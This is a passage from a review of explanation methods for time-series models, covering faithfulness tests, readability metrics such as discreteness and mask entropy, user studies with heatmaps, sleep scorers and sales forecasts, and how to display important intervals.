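The analyst should also test both explanations in two ways, by removing cells and by removing whole intervals. For the cell test, the analyst divides each interval's score by its length. For the interval test, the analyst adds up the cell scores within the same boundaries and plots the model's output against the number of time steps removed. If the interval method does better only when whole intervals are removed, its advantage may come from the form of the test. The analyst must set boundaries, lengths and thresholds beforehand on other data, and give both methods the same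 number of queries to the model.

The comparison should include at least one replacement method that neither explainer uses, because GRAIL's results showed that relying on a single removal method can determine the outcome. It should also report results separately for each predicted class, including classes for which the replacement has no effect.

Analysts can use synthetic data for the missing check if they test some models that rely on scattered readings and others that rely on unbroken stretches. The correct answer should come from a rule the analyst wrote into the model, as with the alarm, not from the region where the analyst placed a pattern. For models that need several readings together, the check should also remove pieces in combination, because removing them one at a time would again give redundant evidence a true importance of zero.

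## Whether people can read the explanation

Readability depends on the reader, so measuring it directly takes participants, whereas an analyst can test faithfulness without showing the explanation to anyone. According to reviews cited by Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, only about a fifth of evaluations of explainable AI include a user study, and about 5% give real users a real task. Höllig and colleagues argue that user studies are difficult for time-series explanations because people have trouble understanding time series even without an explanation. But a nurse looking at a heatmap has the same trouble, which a score computed from the heatmap can't measure.

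### Scores computed from the map

The simplest stand-ins for readability are the number of intervals and the share of the input that the map marks. Lu and colleagues used two others to evaluate CGS-Mask, their search for strips of important cells. Let $m_{t,d}$ be the map's value, between 0 and 1, for channel $d$ at time step $t$. Discreteness counts the jumps between neighbouring time steps:

$$\mathcal{D} = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}| > 0.1\,\big]$$

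Mask entropy is high when many values lie near 0.5:

$$\mathcal{E} = -\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[m_{t,d}\ln m_{t,d} + (1-m_{t,d})\ln(1-m_{t,d})\big]$$

Low discreteness means the marked cells form unbroken runs. Low entropy means each cell is clearly marked or clearly unmarked, so the reader doesn't have to compare shades. The table shows all four measures for maps of the first alarm, which fired because of the heart rates at hours 5, 7 and 8.

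| Map | Intervals | Share of cells marked | Jumps | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate at hours 5, 7 and 8, each marked 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 4 | 0 |
| The same cells with their Shapley values of 1/3 | 2 | 12.5% | 4 | 1.91 |
| Heart rate, hours 5 to 8 | 1 | 16.7% | 2 | 0 |
| Blood pressure, hours 5 to 8 | 1 | 16.7% | 2 | 0 |
| Every cell | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The blood-pressure map has the same scores as the heart-rate interval, and fewer jumps than the map of the three readings that set off the alarm. This alarm never uses blood pressure, so a nurse who relied on the blood-pressure map would check the wrong sensor. The map that marks everything has perfect scores on both formulas but contains no information.

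The formulas do help to separate the effect of CGS-Mask's binary values from that of its strips. On intensive-care records, the entropy was 83.9 with integrated gradients, 0.77 with Dynamask and 0 with CGS-Mask. A mask of only zeros and ones always has an entropy of 0. A version of CGS-Mask that marked single cells also had an entropy of 0, but it had 83 jumps, compared with 46 for the strips, so the strips account for most of the reduction in jumps.

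### Six masks and 254 readers

In 2023, Lu and colleagues also tested their masks with an electronic questionnaire, which drew 254 valid responses from people aged 5 to 83, including schoolchildren, computer science students and retired people. Each participant ranked six unlabelled masks by how well they helped to tell important regions (green) from unimportant ones (red). Of the participants, 168 (66%) ranked CGS-Mask first, and 87% ranked it in the top three. Dynamask, whose masks are smooth and almost binary, came second for 155 people.

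The question favoured CGS-Mask, because a two-colour mask is bound to separate green from red more sharply than one with many shades. In a supplementary survey of 54 people with medical backgrounds, the respondents closest to the intended users, CGS-Mask was again the most popular, but only 42.6% chose it.

A second experiment measured speed and accuracy. Participants saw three masks with four rows and ten time steps, and had to find the row with the largest total score.

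| Mask | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 6.26 seconds | 85.4% |
| Numerical (two masks) | 19.22 seconds | 40.6% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so people did quite badly with the numerical masks. But much of the gap between the binary and numerical masks is due to the task. Participants had to count the ones in each row of the binary mask, but add up decimals in the numerical masks. Doctors rarely need the total of a row. The binary mask also always came second, between the two numerical ones. This order cancels out steady improvement with practice, but not a large improvement after the first question alone.

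CGS-Mask's masks were both contiguous and binary, so neither experiment can show which property helped. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues would have needed to compare binary strips, scattered binary cells, graded strips and scattered graded cells. They had already built the scattered binary version for their computed tests but did not include it among the six masks in the ranking.

Someone can also read a mask correctly without understanding the model. *LLaTiSA* (2026) summarises three levels of chart reading described by the cartographer Jacques Bertin: picking out a single element, seeing relationships and trends, and inferring something that the chart doesn't show directly. Finding the row with the most marks is at most a second-level task. Someone could correctly answer "heart rate" for the alarm without knowing that the alarm requires three readings above 110.

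### Explanations that people called helpful

An earlier study asked people whether explanations helped them. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, worked with a consultancy that wanted to know how its sales activities affected the number of deals it closed each month. Their model forecast this number from records such as the number of client meetings in the current and previous months. Sixty people, mostly with university degrees, each saw ten forecasts. A third also saw explanations from LIME, a third saw explanations from SHAP, and the rest saw none.

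| Group | "Yes" answers out of 200 | Average rating of the user experience (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 86 | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 82 | 3.05 |
| No explanation | 7 | 3.95 |

Saluja and colleagues conclude that the explanations greatly helped people understand the predictions. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the groups answered different questions. The first two groups said whether the explanation helped them understand the prediction, and the third said whether they could understand the prediction at all. Even with an explanation, people answered "no" in more than half of cases. They also liked the survey best when it had no explanations.

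The two methods also explained the same forecast differently. For December 2018, LIME ranked the time that sales staff spent in meetings first, with a strong negative effect. SHAP ranked November's meetings about top clients first, and all five of its leading inputs had positive effects. Both explanations may be correct, since the methods make different comparisons, but a sales manager would draw different lessons from them. The nearly equal numbers of "yes" answers don't reflect this difference, and people who say an explanation helped may only mean that it gave them a reason.

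A stricter test is to ask people what the model will do. Saluja and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because nobody can be expected to guess the exact number that a forecaster will return. *INSIGHTS* (2026) describes a study design that avoids this problem. Participants see six examples of a stock forecaster's predictions, then pick its forecast for new price curves from three candidates. The forecaster repeats the last price with some noise, so the researchers know exactly what participants should understand. *ProtoTS* (2025) measures readability by the share of correct answers on a questionnaire. Each question, such as how a holiday affects a forecast, has one correct answer. Both designs can reveal when someone confidently misreads an explanation, which a yes-or-no question about helpfulness cannot.

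### Equally neat regions in the wrong place

The most informative experiment on highlighted stretches of time comes from Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They generated series of 200 time steps from a random walk and added a 30-step peak for class A or valley for class B at a random position. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so a reader could hardly tell which one mattered without a highlight. Instead of a trained model, they used an "AI" that always gave the correct class, so they knew the true explanation exactly.

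Two hundred people took part, in four groups. One group saw a heatmap over the correct region. The other groups saw heatmaps shifted to overlap the correct region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person first predicted the AI's answer for 20 series and learned after each one whether the prediction was right. Then they predicted 20 more without feedback, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

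| Overlap with the correct region | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Reducing the overlap to 70%, a shift of only nine time steps out of 200, removed most of the benefit. No one in the two lowest groups got more than 75% right. The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive, so the experiment can't show whether small errors in an interval's boundaries matter to readers.

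The heatmaps in all four groups had the same colours, smoothness and general appearance, so their discreteness and entropy would have been about the same, even though some helped people and others were nearly useless. The blood-pressure example illustrated the same problem, but without real readers.

Many people failed to identify the pattern even when the heatmap highlighted exactly the right region. In the group with correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well and others stayed close to chance. Thirty-one of the 51 described a wrong pattern, such as a trend. Part of the difficulty is that the highlight only showed where to look, so readers still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

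The task was deliberately artificial, with one channel, unlabelled axes and no subject matter that anyone could already know. A cardiologist who saw a highlight nine steps away from the QRS complex might notice the mistake, but an engineer looking at data from an unfamiliar sensor would be in much the same position as the participants.

### Sleep scorers at work

Kraft and colleagues tested explanations on eight professional sleep scorers, who mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. The scorers worked without help, with a black-box AI that only suggested arousals, and with a transparent version of the same AI. They used the AI either from the start or after they had finished scoring, as a quality check.

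The transparent version plotted the ten most relevant channels for a minute around the suggested arousal, with dots on the readings whose scores exceeded a threshold. Scorers could choose among three thresholds. Lower thresholds marked more readings, which made the explanation fuller but more cluttered. The system also showed the AI's confidence at every moment, its decision threshold and the arousal's most likely starting point.

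In the quality check, the median score for finding individual arousals was about 30% higher with the transparent AI than with the black box. Most participants preferred having help from the start, which took less time than the quality check. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

The 30% gain is hard to attribute to the explanations. The confidence display alone might have helped scorers as much, because it shows which suggestions deserve a second look. Each condition also used a different patient's recording. On a measure that penalises missed arousals most, the AI alone scored 0.85 on the recording for the transparent check and 0.79 on the one for the black-box check. That gap is much smaller than 30%, but one recording may also have been easier for the scorers. The transparent check also came after the black-box check, so practice may have helped.

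The explanations were dots on single readings, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians would do better with intervals. Most methods that score larger units haven't been tested with users. Jutte and colleagues, who score components such as trend and scale, leave an evaluation with end users to future work. In October 2026, Menadjiev and colleagues evaluated GRAIL on faithfulness, localisation, robustness, cost and completeness, all of which a computer can calculate without input from a cardiologist.

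### How to draw an interval

*Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviews how researchers draw scores on a time series. The difficulties in the table are Schlegel and Keim's own judgements, not results from tests with readers.

| Display | Difficulty for the reader |
|---|---|
| Coloured dots in place of the line | Dots overlap, and later ones hide earlier ones |
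| A line that changes colour | Pale stretches of the line are hard to see |
| Coloured rectangles without the series | Even experts find some of the patterns hard to explain |
| Colours behind the line | The colours dominate a small line, and non-experts need more time |
| A second plot for the scores | It is hard to find the same moment in both plots |

They are more positive about a coloured pipe around the line, thicker where scores are higher, because it draws attention to the important parts without hiding the minor ones. They also note that both experts and non-experts struggle when a high score is next to a low one, because people expect a model to respond to patterns rather than isolated moments.

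An interval avoids that last problem and works well as a shaded band behind the line. One band over hours 5 to 8 leaves the heart-rate curve visible and shows where the episode starts and ends. But an even colour suggests that every reading in the band contributed, including the 104 at hour 6. Sharp edges also suggest a precise boundary, even when the software just cut the series into equal lengths. Fading the edges would avoid implying that precision in that case.

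Bands can't show how intervals work together. In the earlier example of a patient with two episodes of fast heart rate, one alarm goes off if either episode occurs and another only if both do. Both displays shade both episodes, so they look identical. If the display included the word "either" or "both", the nurse could tell whether a faulty reading in one episode could have caused the alert.

The units on the scale matter too. GRAIL shows the regions of an ECG alongside the patient's age and sex as contributions to the log-odds, so readers can compare them directly. These contributions can be added together, which generally isn't true of changes in probability. But few people can interpret a log-odds contribution of 1.43, which multiplies the odds by about 4.2. That raises a probability from 10% to 32%, from 50% to 81%, or from 90% to 97%, so bars of the same length can mean very different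 changes in risk.

Another option is to describe the interval in words. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Mozolewski, 2026) proposes rules that give a range of values for each interval. For the first patient, such a rule might be that the alarm fires if the heart rate is between 104 and 121 from hour 5 to hour 8. This is easier to understand than a heatmap, but it is wrong, because a patient with a steady heart rate of 105 satisfies the rule and does not set off the alarm. Before displaying a rule, the software should test it on other series that satisfy it.

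*Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that models should express their predictions through variables that are meaningful to the user, and connect those variables in ways the user can constrain. People would have to design models to do this, because giving an interval a familiar name doesn't make an existing model reason as a clinician would.

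### Trust in a tidy explanation

Familiar names can make an explanation more convincing than it should be. Menadjiev and colleagues illustrate GRAIL with a single heartbeat and a model that detects a thickened left ventricle. In the figure's caption, they write that the model correctly found no thickening, mainly because of the QRS complex, although the patient's age and the T wave suggested thickening. In the introduction, they say the same figure shows why the model diagnosed thickening in a 68-year-old despite a normal QRS complex, and they add that the voltage threshold is lower at older ages. These accounts contradict each other, and one is probably left over from an earlier draft. But both sound medically reasonable, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to question it.

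The sleep scorers also saw a questionable explanation, a bar chart of the channels that mattered most to the AI overall. The top three were abdominal movement, pulse and chest movement, but clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain's electrical activity. The AI may have learned that arousals often accompany disturbed breathing, or the ranking may be an artefact of the attribution method, which compared every channel with random noise, a comparison that suits some channels badly. Kraft and colleagues knew of this risk and saw unfaithful explanations as a chance to test whether scorers would notice them. The scorers' willingness to adopt the system is therefore not evidence that its explanations were right.

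Asking readers how well they understood an explanation doesn't reliably show whether they did. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people who rated the explanations higher were reliably better at predicting the AI only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct. A hospital doesn't know how accurate its explanations are, so it can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether its staff understand the model or merely like the display.

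A user study of intervals should therefore include some that are deliberately wrong, such as the right interval on the wrong channel or an interval shifted by a few hours. If nurses trust these as much as the correct ones, their trust comes from the presentation. The display can also help nurses check each interval, for example by showing next to it the model's output when a typical signal replaces it. For the misleading map of the first alarm, the nurse would see that the alarm still fires when the blood pressure from hours 5 to 8 is replaced.
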